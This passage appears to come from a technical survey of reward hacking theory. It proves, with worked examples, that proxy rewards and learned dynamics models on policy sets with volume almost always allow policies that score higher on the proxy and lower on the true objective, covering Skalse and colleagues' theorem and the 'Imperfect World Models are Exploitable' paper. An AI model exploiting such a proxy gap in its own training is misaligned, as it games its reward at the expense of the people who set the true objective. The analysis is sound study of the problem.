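These two limits are the positions of the middle option on the two scales. Its true value is halfway from worst to best, while its proxy value is only a sixth of the way. A mixture with weight w is a fraction w of the way up on both scales, so for any w between a sixth and a half, the mixture has a lower true value than the middle option but a higher proxy value. To avoid this, the proxy must also put the middle option halfway, at 0.45. When mixtures are allowed, the proxy therefore has to get the ratio of the differences right as well as the order.

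If only some mixtures are available, the middle option's proxy value doesn't have to be exact. With weights in steps of 1/10, the proxy must not rank the mixture with weight 0.4 above the middle option or the one with weight 0.6 below it, so the middle option's proxy value can be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.48. Steps of 1/100 narrow this range to 0.447 to 0.453, and if every weight is available, the value must be exactly 0.45.

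### Two values that never disagree on mixtures

The same holds for any policy set that contains all mixtures of its members. If the true value J and the proxy value Ĵ have no strict reversal on such a set, then either one of them is constant or

Ĵ = αJ + β, with α > 0

To prove it, plot each policy as a point, with J on the horizontal axis and Ĵ on the vertical axis. A mixture of two policies lies on the line segment between their points, so the points form a convex region. If the region does not fit on a single line, it contains a triangle. From a point inside the triangle, a short move right and down reaches a policy with higher J and lower Ĵ, which is a strict reversal. If there are no reversals, the region must therefore lie on one line, and that line cannot slope down. If the line is horizontal, Ĵ is constant, and if it is vertical, J is constant. Otherwise the line slopes up, which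 gives the equation above.

This is the uniqueness half of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with a weaker premise, since the two values need only avoid strict reversals and may start out with different ties. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, show why the ties make no difference. Suppose policies A and B both have a true value of 0.5, but the proxy gives A 0.6 and B 0.4. Let G be a good policy worth 0.8 on both scales and W a bad one worth 0.2 on both. Now compare A with a 10% chance of W against B with a 10% chance of G:

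| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% W | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 90% B, 10% G | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The proxy broke a tie, and mixing policies turned that into a reversal. The same happens when the proxy adds a tie, with the roles of the true reward and the proxy swapped. Simplifications, which exist for many finite lists of policies, are therefore impossible once all mixtures are allowed.

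De Meyer and Mongin's theorem also covers several objectives. Suppose the pooled value of x must be at least as high as that of y whenever every annotator values x at least as highly as y. If all these values are linear in mixtures, the pooled value must be a weighted sum of the annotators' values plus a constant, with no negative weights. This result, a version of a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955, does not determine the weights.

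Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that the conclusion still holds approximately when the premise is slightly violated. If the pooled value breaks the agreement condition by no more than some fixed amount, it stays within half that amount of a weighted sum. The three options are an example with one objective. The worst violation is between the middle option and the even mixture of the other two. Both have a true value of 0.5, but their proxy values are 0.35 and 0.45, a gap of 0.1. Some linear function of the true value should therefore come within 0.05 of the proxy everywhere. The function 0.15 + 0.5J does, as it gives 0.25, 0.4 and 0.55 where the proxy gives 0.3, 0.35 and 0.6.

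### Policies with memory

A policy with memory can toss a coin at the first step and act on the result from then on, so the set of all such policies contains every mixture of its members. Skalse and colleagues prove that two non-trivial rewards must be equivalent on this set if they never rank two policies in strictly opposite orders. Their argument places every policy on a scale between the worst and the best.

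Some policy is best under both rewards, namely the one with the highest proxy value among those that are best under the true reward. Any policy with a higher proxy value would be worse under the true reward, which would be a reversal. By the same reasoning, some policy is worst under both. Let π_λ be the mixture that follows the shared best policy with probability λ and the shared worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the true and proxy values of π_λ both rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.

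For any policy π, exactly one weight α gives π_α the same true value as π, and exactly one weight β gives π_β the same proxy value as π. If α and β differ, the mixture with a weight halfway between them is better than π under one reward and worse under the other. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and each policy's value is the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards.

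The fractions differ in the two-state example with true reward (0, 3, 1, 1) and proxy (0, 3, 2, 1). Under both rewards, π10 is best and π00 is worst, but π11 is 71% of the way from π00 to π10 in true value and only 50% in proxy value. The proxy therefore ranks a mixture of 60% π10 and 40% π00 above π11, although the mixture has lower true value.

### Policies without memory

A stationary policy has no memory, so it cannot toss a coin once to choose between two policies and then stick to the result. Averaging two policies' action probabilities is also different from mixing the policies. For example, the policy that takes action 1 in state 0 with probability q, and always takes action 0 in state 1, has the same visit counts as a mixture with weight 3q/(2 + q) on π10 and the rest on π00. An even average, with q = 0.5, therefore matches a mixture with 60% π10. The weight rises faster than q at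 first, and the two are equal again at q = 1.

With a small repair, Skalse and colleagues' argument for policies with memory also applies to stationary policies. They conclude that it does not, which is correct only for the argument as stated. The repair works because every mixture, like any other policy with memory, has the same visit counts as some stationary policy. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits the proof of this equivalence to Borkar in 1988, who worked with a countable number of states, and notes that the result also holds for much more general state spaces.

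The matching stationary policy has the same value as the mixture under both rewards. If we plot all the stationary policies by J and Ĵ, the points therefore form a convex region, and the proof for mixtures applies unchanged to stationary policies.

This repair works for the full set of stationary policies, but a designer may care about a smaller set, which often lacks the mixtures. For example, if two nearly deterministic policies prefer different actions, the stationary policy that matches an even mixture of them is far from deterministic, so it falls outside the set of nearly deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger theorem that covers such sets.

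### Every direction is available

With |S| states and |A| actions, a stationary policy has |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities, since the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. A policy set has volume if it contains some policy together with all policies close enough to it. In the two-state example, a policy is a pair of probabilities, or a point in a square, and a set has volume if it contains a small disc in that square.

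Any set with volume includes a policy that gives every action a positive probability in every state. If all states are reachable, this policy's visit counts are all positive. They stay positive after a slight change in any direction that the flow equations allow, so the new counts are also the visit counts of some policy, which we can recover by dividing each count by the total for its state. These ratios change only slightly, so the new policy is close to the old one and also belongs to the set. The visit counts of the set therefore include a small ball of full dimension, |S|(|A| − 1).

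A deterministic policy lacks this freedom because many of its counts are zero and cannot go down. The four deterministic policies of the two-state example are the corners of the kite, so comparing only those policies allows moves only from corner to corner. From a point inside the kite, one can move in any direction in the plane, including those on which the two rewards disagree.

There is a formula for such a direction. Let g₁ and g₂ be what remains of the true reward and the proxy after removing the parts that change every policy's value equally. They are arrows in the same space as the changes in visit counts, and a change d raises the true value by ⟨g₁, d⟩ and the proxy value by ⟨g₂, d⟩. Suppose neither arrow is zero and they do not point the same way, so that the angle θ between them is more than 0. Then set

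d = g₁/|g₁| − g₂/|g₂|

The two values change by

⟨g₁, d⟩ = |g₁|(1 − cos θ) > 0

⟨g₂, d⟩ = −|g₂|(1 − cos θ) < 0

Moving along d raises the true value and lowers the proxy value, and moving the opposite way does the reverse. If the full step would leave the policy set, a shorter step in the same direction has the same effect on a smaller scale.

For the rewards (0, 3, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 2, 1), the angle is 12.6 degrees. A full step against d from the policy that picks each action half the time leads to the policy that takes action 0 with probability 0.527 in state 0 and 0.653 in state 1. This step raises the proxy value from 3 to about 3.05 and lowers the true value from 2.5 to about 2.45.

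The angle also determines how common such directions are. If the visit counts change slightly in a random direction, with all directions equally likely, the chance that the two values move in opposite directions is θ/180, or 7% for this proxy. The formula is the same even in an environment with thousands of dimensions. A smaller angle makes reversals rarer and shallower, but they disappear only when the angle is exactly zero.

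### The theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if a policy set contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the policy set are equivalent on it. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that every state is reachable, but nothing else about the dynamics.

Most of a proof follows from the formula for d. If the two arrows point in different directions, there is a reversal inside the part of the set that has volume. If one arrow is zero, that reward is trivial. Otherwise the arrows point the same way, so one is a positive multiple of the other, and Ĵ = αJ + β for every stationary policy, including those in the set that are far from the part with volume. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* later derived the theorem as a special case of a result about gradients.

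If a proxy correctly orders all the policies within some small distance of a reference policy, without tying them all, it therefore correctly orders every stationary policy in the environment. This does not hold for finite lists, where a proxy can rank a million policies correctly and the next one wrongly.

A reward fitted to data will be at least slightly wrong in some of the dimensions that affect the ranking, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable.

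The theorem also applies to rounded rewards, such as a pass mark that replaces graded judgments. Skalse and colleagues compare a bell-shaped reward with a step function that looks like a coarse version of it. Suppose, for example, that the true rewards for ending up in places A, B and C are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and that the step function gives them 0, 1 and 1. On the three places alone, the step function simplifies the true reward, since it ties B with C and reverses no rankings. But an agent at B might instead go to A or C with equal probability. The true value of doing so is 0.5, which is better than the 0.3 for staying at B, while the proxy value is 0.5, which is worse than the 1 for staying.

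Skalse and colleagues also argue that rewarding only a narrow task can do harm by leaving out other things people value. Such a reward is a proxy for people's broader values, and unless the two order all policies identically, some change of policy scores better on the task and worse on the broader values. They suggest that alternatives to reward maximisation, such as imitating people or optimising under constraints, may be more promising, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from so strict a definition.

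### Restricting training to good or familiar policies

Skalse and colleagues consider two restrictions on the set of policies, and the theorem applies under both. These restrictions might have removed the reversals if the reversals all involved policies that no competent training run would produce.

One restriction keeps only policies whose value is within ε of the best, for some ε > 0. This set has volume. If a best policy is changed to give every other action a very small probability, its value falls only slightly. The new policy is still within ε of the best, with some margin, and so are all the policies near it.

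The other restriction keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take some action with probability at least δ, where δ is less than 1. If a policy takes one action in each state with probability above δ and every other action with positive probability, small changes will not take it out of this set, so the set also has volume.

A single example shows a reversal under both restrictions. The policy π10 is best under both the true reward (0, 3, 1, 1) and the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1). One imperfect copy of π10 takes the wrong action 1.5% of the time in state 0, and another takes the wrong action 4.4% of the time in state 1.

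| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| π10 | 4 | 5 |
| Copy with errors in state 0 | 3.965 | 4.96 |
| Copy with errors in state 1 | 3.97 | 4.94 |

The proxy prefers the first copy, although the second is better under the true reward. Both take their usual action at least 95% of the time and score within about 1% of the maximum under either reward. Making the errors ten times rarer brings the copies closer to π10 and shrinks the loss, which is already only 0.005, but the reversal remains. These reversals therefore hardly matter to a designer who can guarantee near-optimal policies under the true reward. That guarantee is difficult because, in practice, training can only ensure that policies are near-optimal for the proxy.

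A third restriction is common in practice. Many training methods keep the policy close to a reference policy π₀ by limiting or penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In each state it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ over a of π(a | s) × log[π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)]

If π₀ gives every action a positive probability, the divergence is zero at π₀ and changes continuously around it. So for any positive limit, all policies close enough to π₀ are within the limit. The permitted set therefore has volume, and the theorem applies. In the reversal starting from the policy that picks each action half the time, the new policy has a divergence of less than 0.05 in both states. A stricter limit would rule out that policy but still allow a shorter step in the same direction.

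The condition on π₀ is usually met because neural-network policies typically compute their probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero. If π₀ gives zero probability to some actions, the divergence is infinite for any policy that takes them. The permitted set then contains only policies that use the remaining actions, but it still has volume within that smaller space, and two rewards can still disagree there. If π₀ is fully deterministic, the only permitted policy is π₀ itself.

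The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. Milosevic and Scherf write the penalty in standard methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the policy before the current update. With this order, a deterministic π₀ has a finite divergence from its neighbours. A limit of 0.05 then allows any policy that takes π₀'s action at least 95% of the time in every state, and these policies form a set with volume.

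So a designer who wants to avoid reversals by restricting the policy set has to choose a set in which policies can't vary in every direction. Requiring policies to perform well, be nearly deterministic or stay close to a familiar policy doesn't achieve this. Such requirements can limit how far training moves in a direction that raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, but they don't remove those directions.

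### The cleaning robot with probabilities

The cleaning robot's proxy [1, 1, 0] leaves out the kitchen, but it is unhackable with respect to the true reward [1, 1, 1] on the eight deterministic policies. If the robot can instead clean each room with some probability, a policy is a list of three probabilities. The policy (0.5, 0, 0), which cleans the attic half the time and nothing else, has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy value of 0.5. The policy (0, 0, 1), which always cleans the kitchen and nothing else, has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. The proxy therefore ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

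Giving the kitchen some proxy reward helps, but how much it needs depends on how finely the robot can vary its probabilities. Let the proxy be [1, 1, c]. If the probabilities come in steps of 1/10, always cleaning the kitchen is truly better than cleaning the attic 90% of the time, so c must be at least 0.9. Always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom 10% of the time is truly better than always cleaning the kitchen, so c can be at most 1.1. The same two comparisons set the limits for any step size:

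| Step between probabilities | Number of policies | Values of c without a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean or don't) | 8 | 0 to 2 |
| 1/2 | 27 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1/10 | 1,331 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 1/100 | 1,030,301 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| any probability | infinite | exactly 1 |

Each finer grid contains the policies of the coarser ones, and the range for c narrows toward the true value from both sides, although no finite grid determines c exactly.

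Simplification also fails when the robot can clean a room with some probability. Counting rooms, [1, 1, 1], is a simplification of the true reward [1, 1.5, 2] when the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But cleaning the kitchen with probability 0.75 has a true reward of 1.5 and always cleaning the attic has a true reward of 1, while the room count gives them 0.75 and 1, reversing their order.

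Skalse and colleagues compare their result with 2020 work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on proxies that, like [1, 1, 0], depend on only some of the things that matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low, but they assume that each feature brings diminishing returns and that each further improvement in one takes more away from the others. The robot faces no such trade-off because it can clean all three rooms, and once fully trained it loses at most the reward for the kitchen. The theorem on reversals needs neither assumption, so it covers both cases but can't be used to tell how much true reward is lost.

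### Infinite sets without volume

Some infinite but thin policy sets allow proxies whose ordering differs from the true one. Skalse and colleagues give two examples built from the same three policies. Let A, B and C have true values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and proxy values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3.

Suppose the set consists of A and all mixtures of B and C. The mixtures have true values between 0.2 and 0.5, and the proxy assigns 0.3 to all of them. A has higher true and proxy values than any mixture. The proxy ties infinitely many policies but reverses no rankings, so it is a non-trivial simplification.

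Now suppose the set consists of B and all mixtures of A and C. Every mixture with a weight on A between 0 and 1/2 is truly worse than B, but its proxy value is above 0.3, so the proxy reverses their order. (The paper prints the same formula for both sets, but its drawing of the second matches this description.) Both sets consist of a point and a line segment, built from the same three policies. Whether a reversal occurs depends on whether the two policies tied under the proxy are the two ends of the segment, or one end and the separate point.

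A full set of mixtures restricts the proxy more, even if the set is thin. For example, the mixtures of three policies form a triangle, which has no volume in an environment where visit counts have 30 dimensions. The proof for mixtures still applies, so a non-trivial unhackable proxy must place the middle policy at the same fraction of the way between the other two as the true reward does. This is only one equation, and the proxy can still be wrong in every direction that leads out of the triangle. In general, if the visit counts of a set of mixtures span D dimensions, the proxy must satisfy D − 1 equations. There is one equation for three policies that are not on a line, 29 for all the stationary policies in the 30-dimensional environment, and none for two policies.

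The guarantee in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which compares the proxy's best policy with a reference policy, therefore extends to all mixtures of the two. The proxy value and the true value both change at a constant rate as the mixture shifts from one policy to the other, so if they rank the two policies in the same order, they also rank every pair of mixtures in the same order. A company that gradually moves its traffic from an old system to a new one is using such mixtures, as long as each run uses one system throughout.

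A proxy can also rank policies correctly along only part of a curve. Suppose a designer controls the two-state agent only by setting p, the probability of taking action 1 in each state. Under the true reward (0, 3, 1, 1), the value is 0.5 + 5.5p − 3p², which rises until p is about 0.92. Under the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), it is 1 + 6p − 4p², which rises until p = 0.75. If p is capped at 0.75, both values rise over the whole range, so the proxy ranks infinitely many policies correctly. If p can go higher, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.75 raises the proxy value from 3.16 to 3.25 but lowers the true value from 3.02 to 2.94.

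Neural-network policies are a large-scale version of the dial. In an environment with more states than the network has parameters, the policies that the network can represent form a set without volume, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A reversal is still hard to rule out, because it needs only one small change to the parameters that raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other. To avoid this with millions of parameters, the values under two different rewards would have to improve in the same direction at every setting. Skalse and colleagues leave open which infinite sets without volume allow unhackable proxies in general.

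## Learned dynamics models

A proxy can have the right reward and the wrong dynamics. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026), Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues carry the theory of proxy rewards over to this case. They call the true dynamics T and a learned model T̂ exploitable, relative to a policy set and a reward, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π)

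Both values use the same reward, discount factor and starting probabilities. An exploitable pair of models therefore has a strict reversal, and an agent that plans inside the learned model may switch from π to π′ and lose true value.

In the two-state example with reward (1, 0, 0, 3), suppose each action in a learned model leads to the intended state only 80% of the time. Under the true dynamics, π11 is worth 4.5 and π01 is worth 4. In the model, π11 is worth 3.9 and π01 is still worth 4, so their ranking reverses. This happens because π11 gives up a reward in state 0 to reach state 1, and the model underestimates how long the agent will stay there.

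### Why the argument for rewards fails

Two rewards weight the same visit counts differently, but two dynamics models give the same policy different visit counts. A change of policy moves the true visit counts in one direction and the model's in another, and how the two directions relate depends on the starting policy. Dynamics models therefore have no direct counterpart to the explicit reversal direction for rewards, which works from any point inside the region of visit counts.

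Bhamidipaty and colleagues point to a second difference. Any list of numbers can serve as a reward, so every reward has an opposite. A dynamics model has no opposite, because transition probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Averaging two learned dynamics models can reverse a ranking that both get right, whereas the average of two unhackable proxy rewards is always unhackable. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 10 where it stands or try two doors in turn to reach a reward of 100. Both doors are locked, but one model has only the first door open and the other has only the second open. Both models correctly rank staying above going. If a designer averages their probabilities, each door opens half the time, so the robot gets through both a quarter of the time. Ignoring discounting, going then has an expected reward of 25, so the averaged model ranks it above staying.

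### Value as a ratio of polynomials

Bhamidipaty and colleagues work with the policy's action probabilities instead of its visit counts, because the action probabilities are the same under both models. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = Σ over a of π(a | s) × [R(s, a) + γ × Σ over s′ of T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

Each state has one such equation, so |S| linear equations determine |S| unknowns. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving linear equations, gives each unknown as a ratio of two determinants. Each determinant is a polynomial in the action probabilities, and the denominator is never zero because γ is less than 1. The value J is an average of the V(s), so it is also a ratio of polynomials.

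For example, in the two-state environment with reward (0, 3, 1, 1), a policy can take action 1 in state 0 with probability q and always take action 0 in state 1. Its value is (1 + 11q)/(2 + q), which rises from 0.5 at q = 0 to 4 at q = 1.

A nonzero polynomial of degree n in one variable has at most n roots, so a polynomial that is zero throughout an interval is zero everywhere. With several variables, the same argument applies along every line through a small region. Therefore, if an equation between ratios of polynomials holds throughout a small region of policies, it holds for all policies. This property replaces the linearity used in the argument for rewards.

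### From a small region to every policy

The gradient of a value at a given policy lists how fast the value changes with each action probability. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients under the two models.

The first lemma is local. Suppose some direction v raises the first value and lowers the second, so ⟨g₁, v⟩ > 0 > ⟨g₂, v⟩. Take a small step ε along v and another against it. The first value then differs between the two new policies by

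J₁(π + εv) − J₁(π − εv) = 2ε⟨g₁, v⟩ + terms of order ε²

If ε is small enough, the first term determines the sign, so π + εv ranks above π − εv under the first model. The same calculation gives the opposite ranking under the second model. If π has a neighbourhood inside the policy set, both policies are in the set and form a strict reversal. A suitable v exists whenever both gradients are non-zero and point in different directions, and the formula used for rewards gives one.

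The second lemma covers the remaining case, in which the gradients point the same way throughout some small region, except perhaps where one of them is zero. It shows that the two models then rank all stationary policies identically, including those far from the region.

The proof first extends the agreement to every policy that gives all actions positive probability. Two gradients are parallel when certain products of their entries are equal. These equalities are between ratios of polynomials, so if they hold on the small region, they hold at every such policy. Neither gradient is zero at any of these policies, because the policy's visit counts can move in every direction that the flow equations allow, and some of those directions change the value unless the model is trivial. So g₂ = λg₁, where λ is continuous and never zero. Since λ is positive on the small region, it is positive at all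 of these policies.

Two policies that tie under the first model also tie under the second. Under the first model, the visit counts of all policies with a given value form a flat slice through a convex body, so a continuous path within the slice connects any two of them. J₁ is constant along this path, and J₂ changes at λ times the rate of J₁, so J₂ is constant too. J₂ is therefore a function of J₁, and it is strictly increasing because λ is positive. Policies that never take some action are limits of policies that take every action, so the result extends to them by continuity.

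Together, the lemmas give Theorem 1. If a policy set has volume, any two dynamics models that are non-trivial and not equivalent on it are exploitable. The theorem also covers near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies. Its proof uses only gradients of values, so the same results hold for pairs of rewards.

A model can be wrong without being exploitable. If a household robot's model predicts the weather badly, but the weather affects neither the reward nor anything else the robot deals with, every policy has the same value under the model as under the true dynamics. The paper's title is too broad, since the theorem applies only to imperfect models that rank some policies differently from the true dynamics. But an error in a transition that affects the reward will rarely leave the two gradients exactly parallel at every policy.

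### Policies with fewer parameters

As with rewards, the theorem does not cover neural networks with too few parameters to vary every action probability independently, but the local lemma extends to them.

Let w be the network's parameters, and let g₁ and g₂ now be the two values' gradients with respect to w. If both gradients are non-zero at some w and point in different directions, the formula used for rewards again gives a direction v that raises the first value and lowers the second. The networks with parameters w + εv and w − εv then form a strict reversal for small ε. The proof is unchanged because it requires only that the values vary smoothly with w and that w can move in every direction. A network avoids such reversals only if the two gradients point the same way wherever both are non-zero.

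With a single parameter, the condition is easier to meet, because two gradients can only have the same sign or opposite signs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a one-parameter policy in an environment with three states, two actions, a reward of 1 for each step in state 0, a uniform starting distribution and a discount factor of 0.9. The parameter sets the probability of the first action, which is the same in every state. They searched through random dynamics models and found one whose gradient has the opposite sign to the true gradient only near one end of the parameter's range, and another whose gradient has the opposite sign across the whole range.

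The global lemma does not extend in the same way to a restricted family of policies, because policies with equal value may no longer form a connected set. Suppose turning a dial raises the value from 2 to 5 under both the true dynamics and a model, and turning it further lowers the true value to 3 and the model value to 1. The gradients have the same sign everywhere, so the local lemma does not imply a reversal. But the last setting is better than the first under the true dynamics and worse under the model. Comparing gradients within a restricted family can therefore reveal a reversal but cannot rule one out.

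### Uniform noise as a shorter horizon

One model in the three-state example draws the next state from the true dynamics with probability 0.7 and uniformly at random from all states with probability 0.3. If the start state is also uniformly random and γ = 0.9, the value of every stationary policy in this model is 3.7 times its value under the true dynamics with γ = 0.63.

To derive this, let μ be the list of a policy's total visit counts for each state in the noisy model, u the uniform starting distribution, and P the true transition probabilities when the agent follows the policy. The counts in μ add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the noise spreads a total of 0.3 × 10 = 3 evenly over the states before discounting. The flow equations become

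μ = u + 0.9 × (0.7μP + 3u) = 3.7u + 0.63μP

Under the true dynamics with γ = 0.63, the state counts ν satisfy ν = u + 0.63νP. Multiplying this by 3.7 gives the equation for μ, which has only one solution, so μ = 3.7ν. The policy's action probabilities are the same in both cases, so all its visit counts, and therefore its value, are also 3.7 times as large.

Each burst of noise in effect restarts the run. A run averages 10 steps and therefore nine moves, and 30% of those moves, or 2.7, are restarts. Counting the original start, there are 3.7 short runs, each continuing after any step with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The argument requires a stationary policy, because a policy that depends on the step number would behave differently after a restart. For a noise level of α, the new discount factor is γ(1 − α) and the multiplier is 1 + αγ/(1 − γ).

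*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez, 2021) states a related theorem that blending uniform noise into the dynamics model gives the same optimal policy as lowering the discount factor. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to noise with any fixed distribution over next states. In the extended proof, the noise adds the same constant to the value of every action in every state, so it cannot change which action is best.

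Both theorems concern only the optimal policy. The full ranking of policies depends on the starting distribution. If the agent always starts in the same state, the noisy value is the value from that state plus 2.7 times the value from a uniform start, both computed at γ = 0.63. A policy that is best from every state maximises both terms, but other policies may rank differently on the two terms.

With a uniform start, the noisy model ranks two stationary policies wrongly exactly when their order at γ = 0.63 differs from their order at γ = 0.9. This can happen only if one policy earns more early and the other earns more later.

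Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez include an environment with this conflict, a line of states with a reward of 0.1 at one end and a reward of 1 at the other. The larger reward is worth k extra steps if γᵏ exceeds 0.1. This holds for up to 21 extra steps at γ = 0.9, but only up to four at γ = 0.63. If the larger reward is between 5 and 21 steps further away, 30% noise makes the smaller reward look better.

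In the two-state example with reward (1, 0, 0, 3), moving from state 0 to state 1 gives up a reward of 1 per step to gain 3 per step from the next step on, so moving is better only if 3γ > 1, or γ > 1/3. The model at the start of this section, which misses the intended state 20% of the time, is a blend with 40% noise. The noise lowers the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.3, below the threshold, so π01 now ranks above π11. At γ = 0.9, noise would have to exceed 63% to have this effect.

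In the three-state environment, Bhamidipaty and colleagues classify the blended model as equivalent to the true dynamics because both values rise along the whole dial, the true value from 1.23 to 5.70 and the model value from 1.86 to 4.85. But this equivalence depends on changing the action probabilities in all three states together. Policies A and B, for example, are not on the dial. Policy A takes the first action with probability 0.9 in state 0 and never in the other two states. Policy B always takes the first action in state 2 and never in the other two states.

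| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in state 0 at the second step | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Chance of being in state 0 in the long run | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| True value | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Value in the blended model | 2.82 | 2.69 |

Policy A keeps the agent in state 0 if it starts there, which earns reward early. Policy B brings the agent back from state 2, where it would otherwise spend most of its time, which earns reward later. B ranks higher under the true dynamics, but A ranks higher under the blended model. A model can therefore rank every setting of a dial correctly and still be exploitable once the three probabilities can vary separately.

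Designers sometimes add such noise on purpose. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez note that it has the same effect as a prior that adds imaginary observations to the data. If the designer has seen seven transitions from each state and action, and adds three imaginary ones spread evenly over the next states, noise makes up 30% of the estimate. The noise is equivalent to a lower discount factor only if every state and action has the same amount of data. Otherwise, the imaginary observations count for more where there is less data.

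Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found that planning with a shorter horizon can give a better policy when the agent has estimated its model from data. The estimated model has errors, and planning over a long horizon can produce policies that depend on them. A shorter horizon favours early rewards, which can make planning worse with a perfect model, but it can still improve planning with a poor one.

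### Finite lists of policies

For rewards, nearly every finite list of policies allows a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. This guarantee does not extend to dynamics models. It fails in some obvious cases, such as when the discount factor γ is 0, where only the first step counts and the dynamics make no difference. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the dynamics do affect values.

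The example uses two states, two actions and a uniform start, with a reward of 1 for taking action 0 in state 0 or action 1 in state 1, and 0 otherwise. The list contains π01, π00 and π10, where the subscripts give the actions taken in states 0 and 1. Whatever the dynamics, π01 earns 1 at every step and π10 earns nothing. π00 earns 1 whenever it is in state 0. It starts in each state half the time, so its value is at least 0.5 and at least 0.5 below the maximum. With γ = 0.5, the values are 2 for π01, between 0.5 and 1.5 for π00, and 0 for π10.

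Every possible dynamics model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order. So the guarantee that some model ranks them differently without reversing any pair does not hold here. A designer choosing among these policies could use arbitrary transition probabilities and still get the right ranking.

Adding π11 to the list removes this protection. The value of π11 is also between 0.5 and 1.5, because it earns 1 whenever it is in state 1. π00 ranks above π11 in a model where both actions lead to state 0, and below it in a model where both lead to state 1.

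When a list contains only π00 and π11, a non-trivial model, like a non-trivial reward, can only rank the two correctly or reverse them, so the missing guarantee is a problem. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open which tasks and finite lists allow a non-trivial, unexploitable model that is not equivalent to the true dynamics, and they doubt that a simple condition exists.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong rewards

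If a learned model reverses the order of two policies, some wrong reward reverses the same two policies under the true dynamics. Suppose π is truly better and the model prefers π′. The construction in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes the difference between their true visit counts as the new reward:

R′ = F(π′) − F(π)

Under R′, the value of π′ exceeds that of π by ⟨R′, F(π′) − F(π)⟩, which is the squared length of R′ and therefore positive.

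For the noisy two-state model that prefers π01 to π11, the visit counts are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5), so R′ = (1, −0.5, 0, −0.5). Under the true dynamics, this reward gives π01 a value of 0.5 and π11 a value of −1.

The converse fails because a wrong reward can cause some reversals that no wrong model could. Suppose that in every state the true reward is 1 for one action and 0 for any other, while the proxy rewards only a different action. The two rewards give opposite rankings of the policy that always takes the first action and the policy that always takes the second. No dynamics model can change either ranking, because neither the policies nor the rewards depend on the state.

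The construction reproduces one reversed pair but does not always extend to the whole ranking. For example, suppose the two-state environment has γ = 0.5 and reward (0, 0, 3, −1), and a model swaps the effects of the two actions, so that action 0 leads to state 1 and action 1 to state 0.

| Policy | True value | Value in the swapped model |
|---|---|---|
| π00 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| π10 | 3 | 3 |
| π11 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
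| π01 | −1 | −1 |

The model's ordering is π00, π10, π11, π01, which is one of the 12 orderings that no reward can represent under the true dynamics. A faulty model can therefore produce a ranking that no faulty reward could. Someone trying to explain an agent's behaviour by inferring a reward would find none that fits this ranking if they assumed the agent knew the true dynamics.

### Tossing one coin under two models

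When policies can remember their history, the earlier proof for mixtures applies to dynamics models almost unchanged. Under any dynamics, a mixture's value is the weighted average of its policies' values, because the dynamics do not affect the initial random choice of policy.

A policy with memory can also reproduce the mixture by choosing actions at random at each step. To do this, it computes the probability that the coin chose π rather than π′, given the states and actions so far. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel out, leaving only the probabilities that π and π′ would have taken the observed actions. The same policy therefore matches the mixture under every dynamics model. If two models have no reversal on the set of all policies with memory, either one of them is trivial or Ĵ = αJ + β with α > 0.

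Proposition 1 in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* states that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent dynamics models are exploitable on the set of all non-stationary policies. Its proof uses the same coin toss as Skalse and colleagues, who let a non-stationary policy depend on the whole history. But the newer paper lets it depend only on the current state and the step number, and such a policy cannot always reproduce a mixture under two models at once.

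An even mixture of π00 and π11 shows why. A policy with memory can reproduce the mixture under any dynamics by choosing its first action with a coin toss and repeating it from then on. A policy without memory can depend on the first action only through the current state. Under the true dynamics, an agent in state 0 after the first step must have taken action 0, so it should take action 0 again. In the swapped model, the same agent must have taken action 1 and should repeat that instead. So no policy that depends only on the state and the step number has the mixture's visit counts under both models.

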